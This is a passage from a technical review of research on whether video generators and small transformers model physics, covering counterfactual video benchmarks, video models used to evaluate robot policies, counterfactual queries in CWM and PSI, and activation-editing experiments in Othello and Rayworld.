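Counterfactual fidelity mostly tests whether the things that should change do so correctly, because it leaves out quantities that should stay the same. Measures of similarity to the correct video cover more of the picture, but four of them rated the unchanged original video above the output of all seven models. The original matches the correct video wherever the change has no effect, which is usually most of the picture. Counterfactual fidelity agreed much better with people's preferences and ranked the seven models in almost the same order.

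Yue and colleagues had earlier built an editor, VideoPhysEdit, that reconstructs a scene from the video and calculates the result with a physics simulator. On ten cases with simple rigid objects, it scored 0.481, compared with 0.145 for the best of the seven generators. The sample is small, and the editor handles only certain materials and motions, but its score shows that the original videos contain enough information to do far better than the generators did.

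### Changes that should not matter

In *CRONOS* (2026), Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski used a photorealistic game engine to render three kinds of event: an object rolls off an edge, hits another object, or passes behind something and reappears. They varied the camera viewpoint, the surroundings, the category of object or its appearance. A new camera angle or colour does not change the physics, but a higher table or a different object can change the result. Because a first frame rarely determines one outcome, they simulated three versions of each event with different physical parameters and compared each generated video with the closest simulation.

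A video counts as a success if it passes a threshold on every measure, including a stable background, correct motion, unchanging objects and physical plausibility. The team gave some models only a single frame and gave others a five-frame clip as well, which shows the initial speed and direction.

| Model | Success from one frame | Success from five frames |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 36% | – |
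| Wan2.2-14B | 20% | – |
| Cosmos3-Super | 19% | 30% |
| Cosmos2.5-2B | 12% | 23% |
| Cosmos2.5-14B | 8% | 14% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 6% | – |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 2% | – |
| MAGI-1-4.5B | 2% | 1% |

To measure sensitivity, Begiristain and colleagues divide the typical difference in a score between two variants by the typical difference between two runs with different starting noise. If changing the viewpoint shifts a score by 0.12 and changing the noise shifts it by 0.10, the sensitivity is 1.2. Values above 1 mean changing the variant affects the score more than changing the starting noise does.

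New colours and textures had the least influence on most models, whereas colour mattered most in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. Training on far more varied videos may have taught these models that things of any colour can roll. Viewpoint had a large influence on all of them, although moving the camera changes nothing in the scene. The researchers infer that the models' predictions depend on how an event looks from a particular angle rather than on a description of the scene that applies from every angle.

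CRONOS's sensitivity measure compares the quality of videos across variants, so it can't directly show whether the videos show the same motion, such as the same fall seen from two angles. A model that did equally badly on every variant would have a sensitivity near zero. This did not happen much in practice, since the models with the highest success rates were also generally the least sensitive.

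Results from the two sizes of Cosmos2.5 extend Kang and colleagues' finding about scale to realistic scenes. The version with 14 billion weights succeeded less often than the one with 2 billion, mostly because its backgrounds were less stable. Its physical plausibility was about the same. A single pair of models can't establish a trend. The newer Cosmos3-Super, which has a different architecture and training data, did better than both.

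### Mass, which the first frame does not show

A hollow ball and a solid one can look identical. When CausalCascade changes an object's mass, the first frame stays the same and only a number in the prompt changes, for example from 2 kg to 50 kg. In one example, a heavier barrel should have followed a different path and come to rest on the other side, but Wan2.2 generated nearly the same rocking motion for both masses. *Principia* (2026) includes a generated video in which springs push blocks of different mass about the same distance.

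Such a failure could have several causes. The text encoder may not have passed on the number, the network may not have connected it with the right object, or the network may have no rule that links mass to motion. Other evidence doesn't settle which cause is responsible. Kneifl and colleagues could read momentum, which depends on mass, from the activations of video generators, but they note that this isn't enough to make the videos physically consistent.

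A correct video is just as ambiguous. Wang and colleagues raised this problem using the example of the apple that falls when the prompt says it does. Captions containing the word "heavy" probably tend to accompany videos of slow, laboured movement, and a model can reproduce that association without representing mass.

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the wording matters. It uses 319 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair start from the same real frame, taken from a car's camera or a robot's workspace, and differ in one physical detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the videos because no simulator could supply the true result for a real frame. Of the nine models tested, Grok Imagine had the highest average across four checks on each pair, at 51.7%, followed by Veo 3.1 at 50.9%. On the check for the right difference in outcome, the models averaged 40.4%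 for changes in force or degree, 14.2% for friction and 7.4% for the mass of an object.

Cai and colleagues suggest that models do better when a change is visually prominent. The wording of the prompts may also explain the difference. In one pair of prompts about force, a car either crawls slowly or launches rapidly, so a model can get the motion right by following the description. A prompt about mass names the property but doesn't describe the motion, so the model has to work out how mass affects it.

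Their results also suggest that many failures begin with faults in the individual videos. In the 314 cases where both videos passed every check for following the prompt, obeying physics and keeping the scene stable, the outcome was wrong in only 8.3%. These may have been the easier cases. Still, a video that doesn't follow the instruction gives little evidence about whether the generator can predict the consequences.

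One way to separate physics from prompt-following would be to include changes of mass that should have no effect. Suppose a ball of mass m₁ rolls at speed v into a resting ball of mass m₂, head-on and without losing energy. The second ball moves off at speed

v₂ = 2m₁v / (m₁ + m₂).

| Moving ball | Resting ball | Speed of the resting ball afterwards, if v = 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 1 kg | 1 m/s |
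| 1 kg | 4 kg | 0.4 m/s |
| 4 kg | 4 kg | 1 m/s |

A generator that draws slower motion whenever the prompt mentions a larger mass could get the 4 kg target roughly right, but would go wrong when both balls weigh 4 kg, because only the ratio of the masses matters. Researchers could also replace the stated mass with an opening clip in which something hits the ball, so that the ball's motion reveals its mass. PhyCoVE comes close to this because its original videos show the objects moving, though the models still scored near zero when the instruction changed a quantity.

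### Shaking a lamp

Better results have come from models that receive the change as a measured signal and have trained on such signals. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling in an earthquake. They trained small additions to six pretrained video generators on 5,206 of these videos, using the ordinary training error with no term for physics. The models received the ceiling's movement as both video and numbers. They generated the lamp's movement two seconds at a time, first from a single picture and then from the preceding two seconds of video. Before this training, none of the models could produce a normal swing.

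The team then altered the earthquake halfway through a 12-second video by halving it, stopping it or switching to a different one. They compared the resulting change in the lamp's path, Δx̂, with the change in the simulator, Δx:

N = RMS(Δx̂ − Δx) / RMS(Δx),

where RMS is the root mean square over time. A perfect response scores 0, and a lamp that merely moves along with the ceiling scores 1. Wan2.2 scored below 0.5, with changes in the right direction, in 60 of 63 tests. Four of the other models managed this in between 53 and 63 tests, and SANA-Video in 27. The altered earthquakes were unlike any in training, so replaying training videos could hardly have produced these results.

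The models also learned a subtler law. A pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, by a factor of about 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the largest angle in radians. A 60-degree swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10-degree swing. Most training swings were small, and this effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in them, but five of the six models reproduced it when given two seconds of a true swing.

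Given a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, only Wan2.2 produced the right motion, in three of four runs. HunyuanVideo-1.5 left the lamp hanging motionless at an angle, but swung it correctly when given two seconds of motion. It had therefore learned the law but did not infer from one picture that the lamp was about to fall. Some of the failures in CausalCascade may have the same cause, since it also supplies a single frame.

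These results count against the view that video generators can only copy their nearest training case. But the models learned the law from thousands of videos of one kind of scene, so the experiment shows what such a network can learn, not what Wan2.2 had learned before its release.

### Checking video models against real robots

Robotics provides a test with practical consequences. A policy, the program that chooses a robot's movements, takes a long time to test on real robots. Several teams have therefore trained video models to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. Researchers run the policy in the generated video and compare its success rate there with its success rate in real trials.

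Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares predictions from a version of Veo with real trials for eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The video model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones but were too low. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 for eight policies, where 1 means the points lie on a straight line, and a rank correlation of 0.970. These trials took 100 hours of computing on an H100 chip. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the correlation was 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions.

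A model can get such results only if it responds to differences in the robot's actions, and the prompted generators failed most clearly on that part of the test. These results are the best evidence so far that a video generator can serve as a simulator for a practical purpose.

But predictions can correlate highly with real results and still be wrong. If three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time and the model predicts 10%, 25% and 40%, the correlation is 1, even though each prediction is half the true rate. The figures also compare averages over many trials, so the model can get individual trials wrong as long as the mistakes roughly cancel out. And many robot failures may happen because the gripper misses the object, which a model could predict from positions alone, without representing mass or friction.

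The source of the actions matters too. In the Veo and RoboWorld tests, the policy reacted to the generated video, so an early error could affect everything that followed. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the model received the first view and the sequence of actions for each session. If those actions came from the real trials, they may have revealed the result, because a robot that has picked up a cup goes on to carry it, while one that has missed tends to try again.

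Most of this agreement probably also comes from situations similar to the training data. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, with simulation slightly overestimating success, but drew its starting positions from the model's training distribution. Kang and colleagues' models were also accurate within their training range. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the video model. Testing a policy that behaves very differently from those in the training data would show how far the agreement extends.

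## Extracting scene structure by posing what-if inputs to a video predictor

The simulator benchmarks score a video model's predictions of what would happen if something changed. A laboratory at Stanford uses similar what-if questions to find where the objects in a scene are, how they move and how far away they are. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (Bear, Feigelis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, known as CWM. *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (Kotar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes its much larger successor, PSI. In both methods, a researcher changes the model's input slightly, runs the model again and compares the results, without training a probe.

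### A few patches that carry the motion

Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, trained CWM on frames from YouTube clips, with each frame divided into small square patches. The network receives the earlier frames whole but only a random 10% of the patches in the last frame. It is trained to predict the other 90% by reducing the squared error.

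Suppose a cyclist rides past a brick wall. The first frame already shows what the cyclist and the wall look like, so the network mainly needs information about how they moved. If one visible patch of the second frame shows part of the cyclist's sleeve a little further left, the network can infer that the cyclist moved left and redraw them there. A patch showing the brick in the same place indicates that the camera stayed still. The network therefore learns to infer the motion of a whole scene from a few patches, and a researcher can control that motion by choosing the patches.

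### Moving a patch

To find an object in a photograph x, the researcher copies one patch, say from the handle of a mug, and places it slightly to the right in an otherwise hidden second frame. Handles rarely move without their mugs, so the network draws the whole mug further right. The segment consists of the pixels that moved:

S = { u : |F(x, Ψ(x, moved patch))(u)| > 0 },

where Ψ is the network and F measures each pixel's motion between two pictures. In principle this compares a prediction in which the patch moves with one in which it stays put. The second prediction would just reproduce the photograph, so the photograph takes its place. To rule out a moving camera, the researcher can also copy a few background patches into their original positions.

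One such "poke" can be ambiguous, because a hand may move alone or with the whole person. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, therefore poke the same spot in several directions. Their model, SpelkeNet, has the same design as PSI and predicts motion directly. If f_r is the r-th of R pokes and E_r(u) is the average motion predicted at pixel u, they calculate

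A(u) = (1/R) Σ f_r · E_r(u).

Pixels on the poked object follow every poke, so they score high. A dog in the background may also move in the predictions, but in directions unrelated to the pokes, so its products tend to cancel out.

### Adding a mark

Optical flow is the motion of each point from one frame to the next. To measure it at point i, the researcher adds a small coloured mark there in the first frame and runs the network with and without it. Both runs receive the same few patches of the real second frame, so they contain the same motion, and the main difference between them should be the mark. It has landed where the predictions differ most:

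j* = argmax_j |Ψ(x₁ + mark at i, patches)_j − Ψ(x₁, patches)_j|.

The flow at i is then j* − i. The method fails if a visible patch covers the place where the mark lands, so the researchers repeat it with different random patches and average the differences. A mark that is too conspicuous can also cause errors in the network's prediction, because nothing like it occurs in the training videos.

### Shifting the camera

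When a camera moves sideways, near things shift further across the picture than distant ones. PSI accepts a camera movement as part of its input, so a researcher can supply a photograph, request the view from a short distance b to the right, and measure how far each point shifts. If a point shifts by d, its relative depth is

z = b/d.

If a mug shifts by 20 pixels and the wall behind it by 5, the wall is four times as far away. As with segments, the photograph takes the place of the prediction in which nothing changes.

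### The 2025 system

CWM's predictions are often blurred because the model averages the possible futures, as older video systems do. PSI instead predicts a probability for each possible content of a patch, so it can sample one definite future. It works much like a language model, producing a frame one patch at a time, though it can do so in any order. Each patch's compressed code contains no information about neighbouring patches, so changing one patch doesn't change the others' codes. Kotar and colleagues trained a version with 7 billion weights on 3 million video clips, or about 1.4 trillion tokens (the units of compressed video that the model processes).

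The probabilities also help with optical flow. *Taming generative video models for zero-shot optical flow extraction* (Kim, Aw and colleagues, 2025) compares the predicted probabilities at each patch with the mark (q) and without it (p), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q). The divergence is zero if the mark makes no difference, and the largest value shows where the mark landed. On a small sample of real videos, the average error was 5.1 pixels with this method, down from 8.5 when comparing finished pictures.

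| Task and measure | CWM | PSI | Best rival with weak or no supervision | Best supervised rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow in real videos, error in pixels | 23.5 | 11.2 | 13.4 (Doduo) | 20.2 (SEA-RAFT) |
| Flow in simulated videos, error in pixels | 11.6 | 5.1 | 5.3 (Doduo) | 5.6 (RAFT) |
| Segments, overlap with the true ones | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.50 (DINO) | 0.62 (SAM 2) |
| Depth, NYU rooms, share within a factor of 1.25 | – | 0.873 | 0.857 (IndoorDepth) | – |
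| Depth, BONN scenes with moving objects, same measure | – | 0.889 | 0.827 (IndoorDepth) | – |

PSI clearly leads in flow on real videos. On simulated videos, its lead depends on the measure: SEA-RAFT does better on a score that combines position with whether a point is visible (75.1 compared with 65.5). The competing models also use only two frames at a time. Supervised trackers that use a whole video score above 64 on the same kind of measure for real videos, compared with 44 for PSI, although the test conditions differed somewhat.

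The segment scores come from SpelkeBench, 500 pictures that the Stanford researchers selected to contain only things that move as a unit. SAM 2 also outlines logos and parts of objects, which count as errors here, so its lower score partly reflects a different goal. When the models had to find every object without a starting point, SAM 2's best-matching outlines overlapped the true ones more than SpelkeNet's did (0.68 against 0.57), but SAM 2 proposed many more outlines that matched nothing. The depth comparison includes no supervised model, and Vision Banana, which learned from labelled depths, scored higher on NYU photographs.

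### Feeding the structure back

PSI's third step turns an extracted structure into new tokens and trains the same network on them. Kotar and colleagues did this for optical flow by placing flow tokens between the tokens of the first and second frames and training for another 0.5 trillion tokens. The network could then predict the motion first and then the second frame, and a researcher could specify an object's motion with an arrow instead of a copied patch.

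Before this step, the model often predicted that nothing would move, even for a person in mid-stride. Afterwards, the distance between its predictions half a second ahead and real video fell from 307 to 173 on YouTube clips and from 223 to 198 on DAVIS, another video collection. The overlap between its segments and the true ones rose from 0.58 to 0.65. Some of the gain may come from the longer training, which could be tested by comparison with a model trained for another 0.5 trillion tokens on video alone.

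Kotar and colleagues describe the process as a cycle in which better predictions give better structures, which then improve the predictions, but so far they have completed only one round with one structure. The source of the flow also matters. For SpelkeNet, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues computed the training flow with SEA-RAFT, a network trained on labelled synthetic videos. If PSI's flow came from the same source, the improvement would show that flow helps the model, but not that the model can improve itself using only what it has extracted.

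### What the model supplies

Posing what-if inputs to a video predictor avoids two of the main doubts about probing Stable Diffusion. The method has no trained probe, so the structure can't come from a probe's training. The answers also appear in the model's predictions, so they aren't information that sits unused in an inner layer.

The method still relies on a label-trained network, recorded camera movements, and human design. Kotar and colleagues used SEA-RAFT, a network trained on labels, to measure motion in the predicted pictures when extracting segments and depth. Only the flow extraction works without such a network. This is a smaller concern than a trained depth probe would be, because SEA-RAFT measures movement between two pictures and the model has to generate the second one. If the model shifted the mug and the wall equally, SEA-RAFT could not recover their relative depths. The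 camera movements used in training came from datasets that record them. People also defined an object as something that moves together and supplied the formula that converts shifts into depth. Kotar and colleagues designed every query by hand and list automatic discovery of useful queries as an open problem.

The queries also don't show how the network stores any of this. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model requires a representation at an inner layer, whereas these experiments examine only inputs and outputs. That makes them closer to the simulator benchmarks, although they test simpler consequences.

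### How far up the ladder

*Climbing the Ladder of Causation with Counterfactual World Modeling* (Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assigns each part of CWM to a level of Pearl's ladder of causation. In this scheme, the trained network is association, replacing its input patches is intervention, and comparing the result with the observed frame or the original prediction is counterfactual reasoning.

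Comparing two predictions reaches the third level only if the query also carries over evidence about the particular case, because the average effect of an intervention is also a difference between two predictions.

The flow query does this, because the visible patches of the second frame show how things actually moved, and the network uses that motion to predict where the mark would have appeared. Kotar and colleagues therefore call it a true counterfactual, and the query's form supports that label. But a painted mark doesn't affect how anything moves, so the query tests whether the network can follow a surface, not whether it can predict a physical consequence. They call the segment query only hypothetical, because a photograph doesn't determine how an object would respond if moved. The laptop in the photograph, for example, may be glued to the table.

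It is doubtful whether moving a patch is an intervention in Pearl's sense. The network learned to predict the rest of a frame from the visible patches, which is association, and it processes a patch that a researcher has moved like any other observed patch. Moving a patch that shows the edge of a ball's shadow may therefore move the ball in the predicted frame, although repainting a real shadow would not move the ball. The difference between association and intervention matters less for a patch on a mug's handle, because almost anything that moves the handle also moves the mug.

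The camera query has less of this problem. The distance of objects has little influence on which way a camera moves, so an observed camera movement and an imposed one should change the picture in nearly the same way. Kotar and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike in Pearl's ladder, they draw no sharp line between observation and intervention. They hope that more precise controls will bring their queries closer to real interventions.

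Some examples go beyond finding things that move together. SpelkeNet predicts that poking the bottom object in a stack will also move the objects resting on it. Kotar and colleagues use this to decide which object someone could safely remove from a pile. They poke object A and measure the probability that B moves, then poke B and measure the probability that A moves. We would expect an asymmetry if the network represented support, since moving a plate also moves the cup on it, but someone can lift the cup without moving the plate. The asymmetry could also come from the many videos in which people lift cups off plates.

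In another example, PSI correctly predicted from two real frames of a ball rolling towards a bowling pin that the pin would fall. When the researchers moved the ball aside in the second frame, the model predicted that the ball would miss and the pin would stay up. This is closer to a physical counterfactual than the painted mark, because the change affects what happens next. However, it is a single example rather than a systematic test like PhyCoVE.

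### The same questions for ordinary generators

The masking scheme may explain some of these results. To test this, Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues trained a version of VideoMAE with the same patch size and number of frames as CWM. VideoMAE hides the same positions in every frame, so it never has to take the appearance of a hidden area from an earlier frame. Moving a patch in this version produced blurry pictures without accurate object motion. The pictures were further from real ones than CWM's, with a distance score of 166 against 25, and the flow error was higher, at 54.9 against 46.8.

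With CWM's masking, the training task is almost exactly to predict what moves with a visible patch, so the segment query uses an ability that training directly rewards. The masking doesn't specify which pixels belong to a mug, so the network has to learn that from the videos.

Kim and colleagues also tested the mark with two ordinary video generators, using the same sample of real videos. The average error was 74.8 pixels for Stable Video Diffusion and at least 35.4 for Cosmos, compared with 5.1 for the PSI-type model. They attribute the larger errors to the way these generators receive information. Stable Video Diffusion compresses and regenerates whole frames, so a small mark can change unrelated parts of the picture. Cosmos produces patches from top left to bottom right and can't make good use of a few patches scattered across the second frame.

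A different way of asking worked much better. Shrivastava, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Point Prompting*, painted a red dot on the first frame of a real video, added a moderate amount of noise to the whole video and had an unmodified generator remove it. The generators tended to drop the dot because it looked out of place. The researchers therefore computed two noise estimates at each step, one with the marked first frame and one with the original, and exaggerated the difference:

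ε̃ = (λ + 1) · ε̂(marked) − λ · ε̂(original),

where λ > 0 sets the strength. This too extracts structure by comparing two predictions, but it does so throughout generation instead of at the end. A simple program then followed the red dot. The score in the table combines accuracy of position with whether the point is visible, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Generator | Tracking score on real videos |
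|---|---|
| Wan2.2, 14 billion weights | 48.8 |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion weights | 48.6 |
| Wan2.1, 1.3 billion weights | 44.6 |
| CogVideoX1.5, 5 billion weights | 24.2 |
| Wan2.1 (14 billion), without exaggerating the difference | 22.0 |
| No generator, following the point's original colour | 11.3 |

Wan often found a point again after something had hidden it. On lower-resolution versions of the videos, Wan2.1 scored 42.2, compared with 47.5 for Opt-CWM, a descendant of CWM with extra training for motion. An ordinary generator can therefore follow points through time without special masking, and Kim and colleagues' failures are due more to how they queried the generators than to what generators learn. Wan still sometimes left the dot fixed in the frame instead of moving it with the object, or moved it from a person's left leg to the right.

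Shrivastava and colleagues tested only tracking. The segment query is harder to run on such a generator because the generator has no input for a single patch of the next frame. The camera query needs only a generator that accepts camera movements. Kotar and colleagues include one, a video diffusion model called MotionCtrl, in their depth comparison. Its depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 62% of pixels on the NYU rooms, compared with 87% for PSI. On the BONN scenes it reached 80%, matching SC-DepthV2, a system built to estimate depth.

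## Setting a model's internal state as one sets a simulator's

Someone running a physics simulator can change the number that stores a ball's position and let the program calculate the next frame from there. The what-if queries of CWM and PSI change a model's input instead, so they don't show whether the network has an internal state that can be set this way. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) tested this on small networks trained on worlds whose rules they controlled. They edited a network's activations to match a changed state, then compared its next prediction with the true simulator's output after the same change.

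### The board inside Othello-GPT

The experiment builds on earlier work with Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the mover's colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and others trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. It never received a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves, and probes could read the contents of each square from its activations. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on judging probe accuracy, non-linear probes were right 88–98% of the time and linear ones 76–79%.

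The linear probes did worse because their labels marked each disc as black or white. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then recovered the board state more accurately. *How High Is 0.6?* compares such probes with summaries of the moves that ignore the flipping of discs, and finds the strongest evidence for a world model when the probes use these relative labels.

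Both teams also edited the network's internal representation of the board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how Li's team altered the activations to represent a different position, and the predicted moves changed to fit it. Nanda's team got the same result with simple vector arithmetic. The network therefore uses this representation to predict moves, as the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found the board layout in seven language models trained on the game.

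### Simpler rules and a world of moving discs

Brodjian and colleagues wanted to know what makes a state editable, so they used the same network design for four versions of Othello. One has the standard rules, under which a move flips 2.2 discs on average. In another, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, which reduces the average to 0.27 flips per move. The other two versions each use one of these placement rules but have no flips. With standard placement and no flips, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. They changed the colour of one disc in the network's internal state after 20 moves and checked which moves the network then predicted.

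Their other world, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs move across a flat surface in straight lines at constant speed and never collide. An observer at one side sees them along 128 rays, which gives a single row of 128 pixels. Each pixel shows the brightness of the nearest disc on its ray, or zero if the ray hits nothing. Depth appears only indirectly, because distant discs cover fewer pixels and near ones can hide them. The state s consists of eight numbers, the position and velocity of both discs, and the simulator computes

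s_{t+1} = A·s_t and o_t = h(s_t),

where A moves each disc by its velocity and h draws the row of pixels. To change the state, the researchers moved one disc to a random free position and left both velocities alone. They also made coarser versions with 16, 8 or 5 pixels and larger discs.

The researchers trained a separate transformer with about 25 million weights for each world to predict the next move or frame. The networks closed at least 99% of the gap between a guess that ignores the past and the best possible prediction, so poor prediction can't explain a failed edit. These networks are not diffusion models, which the researchers say may behave differently.

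### Three ways to write a state

Let z be the activations at one layer for the latest time step, and s* the state that the researcher wants. The *pseudoinverse* editor starts from a linear probe, f(z) = Wz + b, and computes

z* = z + α·W⁺(s* − f(z)).

W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, gives the smallest change in the activations that moves the probe's output by the required amount. At α = 1, the output is exactly s*.

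*Gradient steering* is essentially the method Chen and colleagues used to move objects in Stable Diffusion. Here it uses a non-linear probe, f_MLP, and takes 100 steps to reduce the mismatch L:

z ← z − η·∇L(f_MLP(z), s*).

The *inverse map* needs no probe. A small network g learns to predict the activations from the state, and the researcher replaces the old activations with its output:

z* = g(s*).

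None of the three editors trains on the outputs that the edits should produce. They learn only from ordinary pairs of states and activations.

The main score, the Edit Index, covers only the pixels or squares that the change should affect. If d_new is the distance from the edited prediction to the changed world's true output, and d_old the distance to the unchanged world's output, then

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new)/(d_old + d_new).

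The index runs from −1, where nothing has changed, to +1, a perfect edit. A second score, Edit Fidelity, is the share of the whole output's error that the edit removes. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if it reaches +0.4 on the index and 0.25 on fidelity.

### Readable states that resist editing

The table gives the Edit Index for each editor and the decodability for linear probes, measured as the share of a trivial guess's error that the probe removes.

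| World | Decodability | Pseudoinverse | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, adjacent placement | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, adjacent placement, no flips | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 pixels | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
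| Rayworld, 8 pixels | 0.89 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |
| Rayworld, 5 pixels | 0.85 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |
| Rayworld, 5 pixels, positions in bins | 0.93 | +0.51 | +0.60 | +0.91 |

The probes decode the board perfectly in the Othello version where all three editors fail completely. A probe can infer each disc's colour from its square there, and it scores 1.00 even on an untrained network. The network does not need to represent colour separately from position, and no training game shows how a disc of the other colour on the same square would affect play.

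The version with adjacent placement and no flips is more informative, because legal moves still depend on colour. The editors fail here too, partly because of the edits themselves. Without flips, the number of moves fixes how many discs each player has, so no game could produce a board with one disc recoloured. When the researchers recoloured one black and one white disc together to make a board that a game could reach, the inverse map scored +0.88. An inverse map fitted only to positions after 20 moves scored +0.86 even on single-disc edits, but it failed after 19 or 21 moves, when the other player was to move. This network therefore has a board that can be set, though apparently in a format that depends on whose turn it is. The finding that simpler rules lower editability applies to editors that must work at every point in the game.

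In Rayworld, neither probe-based editor could move a disc to a chosen position in any version. At α = 1, the disc position decoded with the linear probe changes, but the predicted frame barely does. Alam could not have detected a failure like this when steering VideoMAE, because he measured the result only with the probe.

How the researcher describes the state also matters. Steering improved when Brodjian and colleagues replaced the disc's coordinates with bins, each containing the positions that look the same to the observer. Bins spaced evenly, without regard to the observer's view, still raised gradient steering in the 8-pixel world from −0.07 to between +0.35 and +0.39, although probes decoded those bins less well than they decoded the coordinates. A failed edit may therefore mean that the researcher described the state in the wrong terms.

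### What the inverse map writes

The inverse map g succeeded in every version of Rayworld, so it can calculate, from the disc's coordinates, activations that make the network draw the disc in its new place. To find out what these activations contain, Brodjian and colleagues passed the activations after each of the network's eight blocks directly to the output layer. A rough version of the next frame appeared after block 3, and most of the frame after block 5. The inverse map began to work at block 3, and its success levelled off around block 5. They conclude that the map writes a partly drawn frame, and that the network probably predicts by shifting recent frames and refining the result, without representing the discs' positions in two dimensions.

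If so, the inverse map's success is weak evidence of a world model, because g may do much of the drawing. A separate network of the same size, trained to draw frames directly from the state, scored +0.61 in the 128-pixel world, about the same as the inverse map's +0.59. The inverse map does more than recall training examples, though, since averaging the activations of the ten most similar training states scored only +0.33.

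In standard Othello, by contrast, the inverse map works only after blocks 4 and 5, and writing the unedited board there hardly changes the prediction. Stopping only blocks 7 and 8 from reading earlier moves raised the prediction error by just 0.013 nats (a unit of information), from about 2.03. Stopping every block from block 5 onward raised it by at least 0.258 nats. The network seems to assemble a board halfway through and then calculate the legal moves from it. This is the paper's best evidence for an internal state that works like a simulator's.

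Even successful edits in Rayworld did not last. In a sample of 32 cases, the Edit Index was +0.61 in the edited frame and −0.63 one frame later. The network rereads all the earlier frames at each step, and these still show the disc on its old path. The edit lasted only when the researchers also used the inverse map to rewrite the earlier frames. Wang and colleagues describe the "state" of a video generator as everything observed so far, which suggests that edits to large models would have the same problem.

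### The least a predictor must remember

To explain the results, Brodjian and colleagues use an idea from computational mechanics, a field that studies the structure of processes that unfold over time. A *causal state* is the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible prediction. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | x, u) = P(future | x′, u) for every u,

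where u stands for future inputs from outside, such as camera movements. The simulator's own state is always enough for the best prediction, so the causal state can't contain more detail than it does, but it can contain less. In the Othello version where a disc's square determines its colour, for example, a summary can leave colour out. Under the standard rules, flips make the board hard to work out and the legal moves depend on it, so there are probably few adequate summaries simpler than the board.

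This account also implies that making a network larger, when it already predicts almost perfectly, would not lead it to represent details that the causal state leaves out, because those details would not improve its predictions. Requiring it to predict a wider range of futures should help.

To test this, the researchers changed Rayworld so that each frame came from a different viewpoint. The network had to process the latest frame before it received the next viewpoint. In one version, the step that drew the next frame could read activations only from the step before it, so those activations had to work for any viewpoint.

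| Training in the 8-pixel world | Pseudoinverse | Gradient steering |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Next viewpoint unknown, drawing step reads one earlier step | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| Next viewpoint unknown, drawing step reads the whole history | −0.79 | −0.61 |

Both probe-based editors now succeeded in the 8-pixel world, but in the 128-pixel world they improved only to +0.20 and +0.14. The last row supports the explanation, because a network that can look back at earlier steps after it receives the viewpoint doesn't need a summary that works for every viewpoint. The researchers do not report a control network that reads only one earlier step but receives the viewpoint in advance, so the restriction on reading might account for some of the gain.

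Another of their experiments fits the account less well. They gave the network five fixed viewpoints at once, which determine the discs' positions much better than one does. The causal state should then be close to the simulator's state, yet both probe-based editors still failed. Brodjian and colleagues reply that a network with fixed viewpoints never has to prepare for an unknown one. But their definition specifies only what information a summary must contain, so two networks could keep the same information in different formats, and a probe-based edit might work on only one of them.

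If the account is right, a video generator that accepts camera movements or actions is more likely to form a simulator-like state than one trained on fixed clips. This difference may disappear if the generator can reread all the earlier frames after it receives the action.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Causal abstraction is a more general test of whether a network follows a particular algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as matching each variable of the algorithm with a part of the network. For example, people carry a one from the units to the tens when they add 27 and 64, but not when they add 18 and 11. If a network also represents the carry, we can run it on both sums and copy the part that stores the carry from the second run into the first. Its answer to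 27 + 64 should then change from 91 to 81, because the tens digit loses the carried one.

The part in question rarely lines up with individual neurons. The researcher therefore trains a reversible map φ, usually a rotation, that gathers the variable into a few coordinates:

z* = φ⁻¹(φ(z_first), with those coordinates copied from φ(z_second)).

The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

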